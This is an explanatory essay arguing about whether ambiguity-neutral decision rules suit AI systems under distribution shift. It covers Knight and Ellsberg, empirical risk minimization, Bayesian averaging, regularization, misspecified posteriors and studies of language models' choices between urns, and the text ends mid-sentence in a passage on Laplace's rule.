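# Why ambiguity-neutral models may be inadequate for AI systems under distribution shift

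## Risk, ambiguity and distribution shift

In decision theory, an ambiguity-neutral decision-maker uses a single probability distribution over possible events and takes the action with the highest expected value under it. Doubt about whether that distribution is right does not affect the choice. Standard machine learning is similar in that training fits a model to past data, and the system then acts on the model's estimates. This works well as long as new data come from the same source as the old. When the source is unknown or changes after training, the estimates can be wrong with no sign of it in the training data. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about whether a system should still act as if its estimates were right in these cases.

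### Known and unknown probabilities

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike others to group this way. A gambler can calculate the odds of a die roll, and an insurer can count how many houses burn in a year. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to rely on an estimate. Economists now usually call Knight's second category ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

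Knight thought the insurer's case differed from the manufacturer's only in degree. He also noticed that the insurer's confidence that past proportions will hold depends on assuming that whatever differs from one case to the next differs at random. Counting more houses does not justify that assumption. This matters for machine learning because a trained model also relies on a large table of past cases and an assumption about the next one.

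The distinction between risk and ambiguity may not affect how people act. Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage proposed inferring a person's probabilities from the bets that person prefers, and Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of postulates acts as though they assigned a definite probability to every event. Ambiguity would then reduce to risk. Knight partly conceded the point when he wrote that someone who knows an urn contains red and black balls, but not how many of each, "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal".

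Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn on which many people do not bet as ambiguity-neutral models predict. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player may bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet on | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
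| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Asked to choose between red and black, people commonly take red. Asked to choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", the same people commonly take "black or yellow". Each choice looks sensible alone. Now suppose that the player has some probability in mind for each colour and prefers the bet more likely to win. Preferring red to black requires

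P(black) < 1/3.

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > 1/3 + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > 1/3.

The two choices together require a probability that is both below and above one third, so no single distribution fits them. Changing the prize or assuming that the player dislikes risk does not help, because every bet has the same two possible outcomes and only the chance of winning varies. Averaging over the possible contents of the urn does not help either. A player who gives equal weight to every number of black balls from 0 to 60 gets an average of 30, which makes the probability of drawing black exactly one third, and should be indifferent both times. The two popular bets both have known chances of winning, as the last column of the table shows.

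Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity, a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, its reliability and whether it conflicts. The player in his example knows that one third of the balls are red, but not how the rest divide between black and yellow. Black could therefore have any probability from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the remainder. These possible distributions are the player's ambiguity set, the set of distributions a decision-maker considers possible. A few draws from the urn would give the player grounds to narrow it.

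Ellsberg's own evidence came from informal questioning, as he acknowledged. Controlled experiments have since found the pattern many times, though far from everyone shows it. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three securities. One security paid out with a known probability of one third. The other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion, so people's purchases could reveal the same contradiction as choices in Ellsberg's urn problem. The subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity on average, but they split almost evenly between two models. A model with one fixed distribution was the better fit for 44.8% of them, and a model that weighs worst and best cases differently was the better fit for 42.9%. Whether people *ought* to choose as Ellsberg's players did is a separate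 question that data on their choices can't settle.

### Learning from a sample

Machine learning begins with an unknown urn too, on a much larger scale. The data-generating process is the actual mechanism that produces the data a system meets: the patients who walk into a clinic, the light that reaches a camera, the people who write the emails. Ideally a developer would choose the model with the lowest expected loss under that process, where the loss is a number measuring how bad a prediction is. But the process is rarely known. As Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, set out the standard remedy, the developer puts the observed sample in its place, giving each of the *n* examples a weight of 1/*n*, and chooses the model that minimizes

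(1/*n*) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *n*).

This is empirical risk minimization, and most of modern machine learning is some elaboration of it. ("Risk" in this phrase means expected loss.) It comes with a guarantee, which Muandet (2025), in *Imprecise Generalisation*, states for a finite list of candidate models. Let *H* be the number of candidates and let losses lie between 0 and *B*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the chosen model exceeds that of the best candidate by less than

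*B* × √[(2 log 2*H* + 2 log 1/δ) / *n*].

With 1,000 candidates, losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the gap is below 0.05. With a million examples, it is below 0.005. This guarantee requires the examples to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and it applies only to the expected loss under that distribution. Muandet distinguishes data uncertainty, which comes from having only a finite sample, from distribution uncertainty, which is doubt about which distribution the model will face. The formula bounds the effect of data uncertainty but does not represent distribution uncertainty.

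Bayesian learning handles doubt more explicitly. The learner starts from a prior, a set of weights on candidate models reflecting how plausible each one is before the data arrive. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that model and rescales the results to sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses about Ellsberg's urn, that it holds 20 black balls or that it holds 40. The learner draws a black ball and puts it back. A black ball was twice as likely under the 40-ball hypothesis, so the posterior weights are one third for 20 balls and two thirds for 40, and the probability of black on the next draw rises from 1/3 to 10/27, about 0.37.

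Suppose now that the urn really holds five black balls. Neither hypothesis is true, so the learner can't reach the truth by reweighting them. This is called misspecification, which means that none of the models a learner considers is the true data-generating process. After many draws, the learner will be nearly certain of the 20-ball hypothesis because it fits the draws better than the other, and will keep forecasting a 22% chance of black even though black turns up about 6% of the time. Its forecasts are then badly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

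### Three kinds of distribution shift

Unlike an urn, whose contents stay the same between draws, many data sources change. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it also causes errors in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Researchers usually classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Below, *x* is the input, such as an image or a list of symptoms, and *y* is the label the model has to predict.

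In covariate shift, the input distribution P(*x*) changes while the relation P(*y* | *x*) between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The objects are the same, but the brightness and contrast differ from those in the training images.

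The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a more expensive example. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or exercise, but it would have been of little use on real patients.

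Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(*y*), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(*x* | *y*), stays fixed. For example, a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. Suppose that 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom. When 1% of the population is sick, about 8% of people with the symptom have the disease. If an outbreak raises the share of sick people to 10%, then 50% of people with the symptom have it. A model trained before the outbreak would still estimate the probability at about 8%.

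In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same *x* should get a different *y*. The textbook's examples include diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which doctors revise, and American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. A translation system that learned one region's usage would get the word wrong in another.

Real shifts may not fit these categories. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), a theoretical paper on shifts that combine changes in inputs and labels, notes that researchers favour assuming pure covariate or pure label shift partly because it keeps the computation manageable, and that critics find this assumption too narrow for common tasks. A system's own decisions can also cause a shift. In the textbook's example, a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, everyone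 applies in Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy, which changes both the inputs and their relationship to repayment.

### The argument in four premises

The case against ambiguity-neutral AI systems joins the economists' unknown probabilities to the statisticians' changing distributions. It runs as follows.

1. The estimated distribution may differ from the one a system meets in use, in ways that the training data cannot reveal.
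2. An ambiguity-neutral system decides as if its estimate were the truth.
3. Deciding in this way produces large losses that the system could have avoided.
4. Other decision rules avoid those losses at an acceptable cost.

The argument needs all four, and a critic can dispute each of them.

A simple example shows that hidden differences are possible. In the textbook chapter, every label in a cat-and-dog classification task flips while the pictures stay the same. Nobody who sees only the new pictures could tell that anything had changed. But no decision rule, however cautious, can protect a system against a world in which anything may happen. The argument against ambiguity-neutral models therefore needs shifts that are too large to ignore but limited enough to prepare for. How common those are depends on the application. The same chapter describes extreme concept shifts as rare in practice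 and gradual ones as usual, and some shifts have a standard remedy. Under covariate shift, a developer with unlabelled inputs from the new setting can give more weight to the training examples that resemble them. This works only if the training data had some chance of containing every kind of input that now occurs.

A Bayesian is likely to object to the words "as if its estimate were the truth", because a learner with a prior over many models has already accounted for its doubt by weighting them. But the weighted average is again a single distribution, as it was for the player who averaged over the contents of the urn, and differences between the models affect the final choice only through that average. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contrasts this averaging with an agent that keeps several models without weighting them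 and judges each course of action by the model least favourable to it.

Whether AI systems are ambiguity-neutral is also an empirical question. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unstated mix. Most of the models picked the known urn nearly every time, far more consistently than people do. This is weak evidence about how such a system treats its own estimates when it acts, but it suggests that one cannot simply infer a system's attitude to ambiguity from its training method. Some models also output estimates of their own uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows a model trained on a sine curve from −π to π. Outside that range, its predictions are wrong and its error band widens. The wider band is useful to a person looking at the graph,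 but it changes what a system does only if the decision rule uses it.

The premise about losses is harder to establish than it looks, because distribution shift hurts any system that learned from the wrong data, whatever its attitude to ambiguity. To blame neutrality for a loss, one has to show that a better action was available at the time, such as asking a person or slowing down, and that a different decision rule would have chosen it without hindsight. In the blood test example, the startup had students' blood but needed samples from healthy older men. A cautious rule might have led the startup not to rely on the test, but it could not have made the test work without those samples.

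Caution can mean giving up better odds. Maxmin expected utility, a well-known alternative, selects the action whose lowest expected utility over the ambiguity set is highest, so a player who follows it bets on red rather than black in Ellsberg's urn. If all 60 of the other balls are black, the player has accepted a one-in-three chance of $100 when two in three was available. That may be reasonable when a bad outcome would be ruinous, and unreasonable when the same small bet is repeated every day. It also depends on who chooses the ambiguity set, and how. Ellsberg's player could take the limits from the description of the urn, but the developer of an AI system has to decide which changes in the world to count as possible, with only the training data and some judgement to go on.

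## What makes a learning system ambiguity-neutral

Under Premise 2, an ambiguity-neutral system decides as if its estimate were the truth. Economists derive this behaviour from subjective expected utility, a theory of consistent choice, and the derivation applies to machine learning with few changes.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

The theory describes an act by its consequence in each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leaves a person dry if it rains and burdened if it doesn't. Bariletto and colleagues list five conditions on how a person ranks acts. The ranking covers every pair of acts and contains no cycles. An act whose consequence is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. No act is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, and the person is not indifferent among all acts. The remaining condition,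 the independence axiom, concerns mixtures. If a person prefers act *f* to act *g*, then for any act *h* and any probability δ between 0 and 1, the person also prefers

δ*f* + (1 − δ)*h* to δ*g* + (1 − δ)*h*.

Anyone who meets all five conditions ranks acts by the value

*V*(*f*) = Σ *Q*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, *u* is a utility function and *Q* is a single probability distribution.

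Independence is the axiom that forces neutrality. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and a player prefers a ticket with a known 45% chance of $100 to a $100 bet on heads, because the coin might rarely land heads. Now suppose each option is mixed with a $100 bet on tails, so that a fair draw decides which of the two the player gets. The mixture of heads and tails wins half the time, whatever the bias. The mixture of the ticket and tails wins between 22.5% and 72.5% of the time, depending on the bias. A player who dislikes unknown odds will now prefer the mixture that contains heads, which reverses the first preference and violates independence.

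For an expected-utility maximizer, a half-and-half mixture is worth the average of its parts:

*V*(½*f* + ½*h*) = ½*V*(*f*) + ½*V*(*h*).

Mixing the same tails bet into both options therefore adds the same amount to both values, so their ranking can't change. Two ambiguous bets that cancel each other out have no special appeal to such a person. Economists' later theories of ambiguity aversion weaken the independence axiom to allow for that appeal.

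### From choices to trained models

Bariletto and colleagues apply the theory to learning by treating the data-generating process *p* as the unknown state. The act is the choice of a model's parameters, θ, and the consequence in each state is the model's expected loss under that state's process. The learner minimizes loss, whereas the economic agent maximizes utility. To rank parameters, the learner needs weights *Q* over the possible processes.

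Empirical risk minimization puts all the weight on one process, the distribution of the observed sample itself, called the empirical distribution. A Bayesian learner spreads its weight over many processes according to the posterior, and minimizes the average of their expected losses. Writing *z* for a possible example, the average is

Σₚ *Q*(*p*) × [Σ_z *p*(*z*) × loss(θ, *z*)] = Σ_z [Σₚ *Q*(*p*) × *p*(*z*)] × loss(θ, *z*).

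The two sides differ only in the order of summation. The bracket on the right is the posterior's mean distribution, or posterior predictive, which gives each *z* its average probability over all the processes. The average loss over a posterior therefore equals the loss under this mean distribution, so two learners with the same mean distribution make the same choice, however much their posteriors differ in spread. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, conclude that this procedure puts the predictive distribution "on the same footing as an objectively known probability distribution".

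Suppose a clinic's system decides whether to order a test for patients with certain symptoms. Missing the disease carries a loss of 100, and the test carries a loss of 12 and never fails. At one clinic, every model in the system gives a 10% chance of disease. At another, the system gives equal weight to two models, one giving a 2% chance and the other 18%. The mean is 10% at both clinics, so sending a patient home has an expected loss of 10, and both systems send the patient home. If the 18% model is right, the expected loss at the second clinic was really 18, and its system should have ordered the test. Only the second system includes a model that favors testing, but both systems base the decision on the mean alone, so they make the same choice.

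When a loss depends on several outcomes at once, the identity requires a mean distribution over those outcomes jointly. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that recommends two films to a viewer of unknown type. Half of viewers almost certainly like film A and dislike film B, and the other half have the opposite taste. One type likes film C 73% of the time and film D 50% of the time, and the other type has these rates reversed. Judged one by one, C and D look best, with an average of about 62% against 50% for A and B. But a viewer of either type has a 13.5% chance of disliking both C and D, while almost everyone likes one of A and B. The joint distribution captures this because it records that a viewer who dislikes A almost certainly likes B. Uncertainty about the viewer's type then affects the choice. The service is still ambiguity-neutral,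 because it ranks pairs of films by expected value under a single distribution.

### Regularization as a neutral choice

A model trained by empirical risk minimization can fit chance patterns in its sample, and developers often counter this with regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values. Bariletto and Ho show that this penalty, which looks like caution about the data, can also come from ambiguity-neutral averaging.

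Their learner starts from a Dirichlet process, a prior over entire distributions. It has two settings: a guessed distribution *p*₀ and a number α that expresses confidence in the guess. After *n* examples, the posterior's mean distribution is

*n*/(α + *n*) × (empirical distribution) + α/(α + *n*) × *p*₀.

The learner thus predicts that the next example will be either a repeat of an old one or a fresh draw from the guess. When α is 10 and there are 90 examples, the guess has a tenth of the weight. By the identity above, the learner's average loss is the sum of the loss on the sample and the loss under the guess, with the same weights. The loss under the guess acts as the penalty.

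Ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear model, is a special case. The model predicts *y* as θ·*x*, the sum of the inputs *x*ⱼ times their coefficients θⱼ, and its loss is the squared error. Suppose that under *p*₀, the output and all the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. When the squared error (*y* − θ·*x*)² is multiplied out, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves an expected loss under the guess of 1 + Σθⱼ². Putting this into the weighted sum, dropping the constant and rescaling gives

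(1/*n*) × Σ(*y*ᵢ − θ·*x*ᵢ)² + (α/*n*) × Σθⱼ²,

which is the quantity that ridge regression minimizes. Under the guess, the inputs carry no information about the output, so it pulls every coefficient towards zero. Take one input, α at 10, and ten examples whose squared inputs sum to 10. If the unpenalized slope is 2, the ridge slope is 1. With a thousand examples of the same kind, the ridge slope is 1.98.

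Bariletto and Ho recover the LASSO, another common method, in a similar way, but the variances in *p*₀ then depend on the coefficients being considered. This makes the LASSO harder to interpret as a choice made under one fixed belief.

The same holds for data from several sources. Bariletto and colleagues consider health records from different age brackets, each with its own data-generating process, where the similarity between processes is unknown. The neutral criterion for a bracket combines the loss on its own records, the loss on everyone's records and the loss under a guess. If a bracket has 50 records and its α is also 50, its own records get half the weight. This learner represents in detail how groups might differ, but it still uses one mean distribution for each group.

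### Point estimates, averages and risk aversion

Some criticisms of neutral systems apply only to systems that use a single best model. Suppose that new evidence at the second clinic shifts the weights to 60% for the 2% model and 40% for the 18% model, and that the test now costs 5. Under the more probable model, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 2, so a system that uses only that model sends the patient home. A Bayesian system uses the average, 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 18% = 8.4%, which gives an expected loss of 8.4, so it orders the test. Both systems are ambiguity-neutral by definition, but the Bayesian one avoids a mistake that comes from ignoring the less probable model. Evidence that point estimates are overconfident is therefore not, by itself, evidence against Bayesian averaging.

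Risk aversion is a dislike of variable outcomes, even when the odds are known. A risk-averse person may take a sure $50 over a fair coin toss for $100. Expected utility allows for this if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. But someone with such a utility function still values a known 50% chance of $100 as much as an unknown chance that averages 50%.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a 2022 DeepMind paper, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues illustrate these differences with boxes of marbles. They define a Bayes-optimal agent as one that maximizes expected payoff under its prior and whatever it has learned. They call such an agent risk-neutral because only the expected payoff matters to it, and ambiguity-neutral because it acts in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. Their risk-averse agent subtracts the payoff's variance from its mean. Their ambiguity-averse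 agent is risk-neutral but judges each box by the worst of several priors.

An agent picks the left or the right box, each of which holds ten marbles, and receives the payoff of one marble drawn at random. There are four cases:

- In case (a), the left box pays −0.4 on average and the right box +0.4, with equal variance.
- In case (b), the left box pays 0 for certain, and the right box pays +1 or −1 with equal chances.
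- In case (c), the left box has known payoffs that average 0, and the right box holds blue marbles whose payoffs nobody has disclosed.
- Case (d) is like case (c), except that the agent knows the payoffs of some of the marbles in the right box.

| Agent | Case (a) | Case (b) | Case (c) | Case (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no prior | right | indifferent | undefined | undefined |
| Risk-averse, no prior | right | left | undefined | undefined |
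| Bayes-optimal, with prior | right | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with prior | right | left | left | left |
| Ambiguity-averse | right | indifferent | left | left |

The agents without a prior have no answer in cases (c) and (d) because they can't compute an average. The agents with a prior treat each blue marble as equally likely to pay −1, 0 or +1. The Bayes-optimal agent then values the right box at zero and is indifferent, just as it was in case (b), where it knew the odds.

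Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the ambiguity-averse agent differs from every other agent in at least one case, and infer that risk aversion and a prior cannot explain its choices. The table does not quite prove this, because a risk-neutral Bayesian who expects blue marbles to lose money on average would behave the same way, choosing right in case (a), being indifferent in (b) and choosing left in (c) and (d). The paper addresses this possibility by swapping the winning and losing colours, as Ellsberg did. An ambiguity-averse agent avoids the unknown urn both before and after the swap, which no single prior can explain.

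Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can favour opposite choices. Under the even prior, a single draw from the right box in case (c) has a variance of 2/3, because two of the three possible payoffs are one unit from the mean. (The paper gives 20/3, which is the sum over all ten marbles.) A draw from the right box in case (b) has a variance of 1. Between these two boxes, the risk-averse agent with a prior would therefore take the one with unknown payoffs, while the ambiguity-averse agent would take the one with known odds if the blue marbles lose on average under at least one of its priors.

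### When a Bayesian can look first

The spread of the posterior matters only when a system can gather information before deciding. In the original example, where the test costs 12, suppose that a laboratory can tell the system which of its models is right. This information has no value at the clinic where all the models give the same chance of disease. At the other clinic, the system would send patients home if the chance of disease is 2%, at an expected cost of 2, and test them if it is 18%, at a cost of 12. The expected cost averages 7 with the laboratory's information and 10 without it, so the information is worth up to 3 per patient.

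Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, generalize this calculation. They measure a system's uncertainty as the expected loss, under its own predictions, of its best available action, and they value new data by the expected reduction in that loss. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, similarly distinguishes predicting a label, where all sources of uncertainty count together, from choosing which examples to pay experts to label, where the useful part is the uncertainty that more data would remove.

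Wen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayesian seeks out the option it knows least about. An agent repeatedly chooses among several actions. All but one pay 1 with a known probability of one half, and the last pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal chances. On the first round, every action has the same expected reward. Over 100 rounds, an agent that keeps to the known actions expects 50. An agent that tries the last action first, and keeps it only if it pays, expects

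½ × 100 + ½ × (99 × ½) = 74.75.

To find this plan, the agent has to know that the last action's results will all be alike. Accurate predictions of one round at a time don't contain that information. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that optimal predictions of each outcome separately can lead to decisions no better than random, and that accurate joint predictions of several outcomes avoid the problem.

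The agent in this example is still ambiguity-neutral. It ranks whole plans by expected reward under one distribution over sequences of outcomes, and it tries the unknown action because doing so raises that expected reward. A strongly ambiguity-averse agent might never try it.

The agent also uses that single distribution to judge how much information is worth. Because the true data-generating process is unknown, a system usually has to estimate the value of new data by simulating them with its own model. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested a popular estimate of how much there is to learn, using very simple settings with exact Bayesian updating and a model guaranteed to converge to the truth eventually. The estimate could still be far off when the system had seen few examples. The problem is worse under distribution shift, because a system whose prior gives no weight to a shift will assign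 no value to checking for one.

### How far language models fit the definition

Pretraining comes close to the ambiguity-neutral ideal. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A predictor minimizes this loss on average by reporting its real probabilities. Documents come from many kinds of source, and the model has to infer the kind from the text so far. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that a learner with memory that minimizes its loss over many such tasks will behave exactly as if it predicted from a posterior's mean distribution, whether or not it computes a posterior internally. Real models only approximate this optimal learner.

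Next-token training also preserves some information about spread. Wen and colleagues compare two agents who both expect a coin to land heads with probability 2/3. One is certain that this is the coin's bias. The other thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. After seeing one head, the first agent still gives heads a probability of 2/3, while the second gives it a probability of 1. The next-token losses along a document add up to the loss on the whole document, so a model trained on records of such coins has to learn which way of updating is right.

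Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to earn more reward on average over its training tasks. This objective is neutral too. A policy that usually does well but occasionally fails badly scores the same as a steady one with the same average. Training also cannot reward a cautious action that the model never tries. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) notes that this stage can reinforce only what the model samples, so it depends on how well the model has learned the full range of possible continuations.

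The resulting behaviour need not be neutral. People who dislike unknown odds write about their choices, and a neutral predictor of that text would reproduce their dislike. Human raters may also reward answers that show it. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to models that developers have long since replaced. On six questions about preferences, including one of Ellsberg's, larger and newer models answered more like people and less like expected-utility maximizers. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question and Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about probability judgements, larger and newer models tended to give more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. The economists conjecture that training on human feedback explains part of the shift in preferences, but they did not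 test this.

The models that preferred known urns in *Sparks of Rationality* were also nearly risk-neutral. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the payment. Reasoning models also did well on the paper's test of the independence axiom. This result is compatible with ambiguity aversion, because every lottery in the test had stated probabilities and the prompts told the model to maximize its money.

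Even the urn result does not rule out neutrality. A neutral agent with an even prior values both urns equally, so it could pick the known one every time as a tiebreak. Only red balls won in the example prompt, so a neutral agent that expected slightly fewer red balls in the unknown urn would also pick the known one. A better test would reduce the known urn to 24 winning balls out of 50 and also offer the bet on the other colour. An agent that still chose the known urn for both bets could not be neutral.

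It is also hard to work backwards from a model's choices to the distribution it acts on. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fits a rule in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(α × expected utility),

where this α is unrelated to the one in the Dirichlet process. At α = 0 choices are random, and as α grows they approach perfect maximization. Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. In simulations, α was easy to estimate, but many combinations of beliefs and utilities fitted the same choices almost equally well. The method also assumes expected utility from the start, so a high α cannot show that a model is ambiguity-neutral. Premise 2 is therefore better supported as a description of how developers train language models than as a description of how the finished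 models choose.

Language models also make little use of the option to gather information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) studied questions with unclear wording, which is a different sense of "ambiguity". Models could often tell that a question was unclear when asked whether it was, but when simply given the question, they almost always answered it without asking what the user meant, although Claude models asked more often than others. A Bayesian would ask whenever the user's clarification was worth more than the trouble of asking, as it usually would be for a high-stakes question with two plausible readings.

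## Why more data may not correct the estimated distribution

Premise 1 was that a system's estimated distribution may differ from the one it meets in use, in ways that cannot be detected from the training data. Collecting more data may not correct the estimate. For Bayesian learners, a theorem supports this remedy, but only if the learner's prior already includes the true distribution.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

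A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true data-generating process a weight above zero, however small. Learning theorists call such a problem realizable. The learner's probability for a whole sequence of data is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so it can't be lower than the truth's own term in that sum. That term is the truth's prior weight *w* times the probability of the data under the truth. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about log loss, the loss used in next-token training:

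learner's total log loss ≤ total log loss under the truth + log(1/*w*).

If *w* is one in a thousand, the learner's total loss is at most about 10 bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start, however long the sequence runs. Because this excess stays bounded as predictions accumulate, the learner's forecasts must eventually come close to the true probabilities. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites the related merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins and notes that it covers only what the agent encounters while following its policy. The agent can therefore stay wrong forever about an action it never tries.

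The guarantee also doesn't limit how late the learning can happen. Suppose a learner gives a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that labels will keep their present meaning and 0.001 to the hypothesis that they will flip next March. Until March, both hypotheses give the data the same probability, so no amount of data changes their odds. If the labels do flip, the learner will have given the first new label a probability of about 0.1%. It then recovers almost at once, with its 10 bits of loss concentrated in a single forecast. A learner can therefore do very well by total log loss even if its first mistake causes serious harm.

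### The closest wrong model

When none of the hypotheses is true, the same calculation works for whichever of them predicts best. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that a bound of this kind holds even if the models are completely wrong. "Best" here means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true process *p*. For a model *q*, this is

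D(*p*, *q*) = Σ_z *p*(*z*) × log[*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*)],

the average extra log loss from forecasting with *q* when *p* is true. After *n* independent draws, the posterior odds of model *a* against model *b* are roughly

prior odds × exp(*n* × [D(*p*, *b*) − D(*p*, *a*)]),

so even a small difference in divergence eventually settles the matter. In the earlier urn with five black balls, the 20-ball hypothesis beats the 40-ball hypothesis by 0.28 per draw. After 50 draws, the odds in its favour are typically over a million to one.

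*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, for a wide range of model classes, the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence from the data-generating distribution. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by examples that this concentration requires assumptions beyond the usual ones.

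Closeness in this sense is no assurance that a model is good for decisions. The divergence weights each error by how often the outcome occurs, whatever the outcome costs. Take a factory that classes each day as normal, as having a minor fault or as having a major failure, and a learner with two models of it:

| | Normal | Minor fault | Major failure | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
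| Truth | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Model A | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.037 |
| Model B | 78% | 21% | 1% | 0.053 |

After 1,000 days, the posterior typically favours model A by nearly eight million to one. Suppose a major failure costs 1,000 and daily maintenance, which prevents it, costs 5. Skipping maintenance has a true expected cost of 10 a day, but under model A it is 0.1, so the learner skips it. Model B would have led to the right choice. As *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) explains, a misspecified Bayesian ends up using the same closest model to compute whichever quantity the user cares about.

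The learner still becomes more confident as it gets more data. Suppose it estimates an average from noisy measurements and assumes that the noise has variance 1 when it is really 4. Its 95% interval will contain the true average only about 67% of the time. This coverage is the same for a hundred measurements or a million, because the interval shrinks at the same rate as the error. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that under misspecification the actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

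Grünwald and van Ommen describe a starker case, in which a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. The hypotheses are equally bad, but each head multiplies the odds for 80% by four and each tail divides them by four, so 55 heads in 100 tosses leave the learner favouring 80% by over a million to one. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven in more than a third of such runs. Longer runs make the false confidence worse because the typical gap between heads and tails grows with the number of tosses.

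### Two coin sequences

So far the source of the data has stayed the same. Gelb gives two sequences in which the order of the outcomes matters and the learner's model leaves it out. The learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and starts with equal weight on every bias. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is

(*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin really has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it.

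In the first sequence, heads and tails alternate, and the forecast converges to one half. Gelb counts this as a reasonable approximation, since no fixed bias comes closer. The forecast is also calibrated, because half the tosses land heads. But the learner treats a fully predictable sequence as chance, and anyone who knew the pattern could sell the learner losing bets at odds that look favourable.

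The second sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last.

| Tosses so far | Heads | Tails | Forecast for the next toss | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 10 | tails, 11/17 (65%) | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | heads, 22/33 (67%) | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | tails, 43/65 (66%) | 64 heads |

At the end of each run, the learner assigns a probability of about two thirds to that run's outcome, which will not appear at all in the next run. The runs alternate between the two outcomes and double in length, so the latest run makes up about half of all the tosses, the previous run with the same outcome about an eighth, and the one before that about a thirty-second, and ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔. The forecast then favours the wrong outcome for the first 5 tosses of the 16-toss run, the first 11 of the next run and the first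 21 of the one after, so each correction takes longer as data accumulate.

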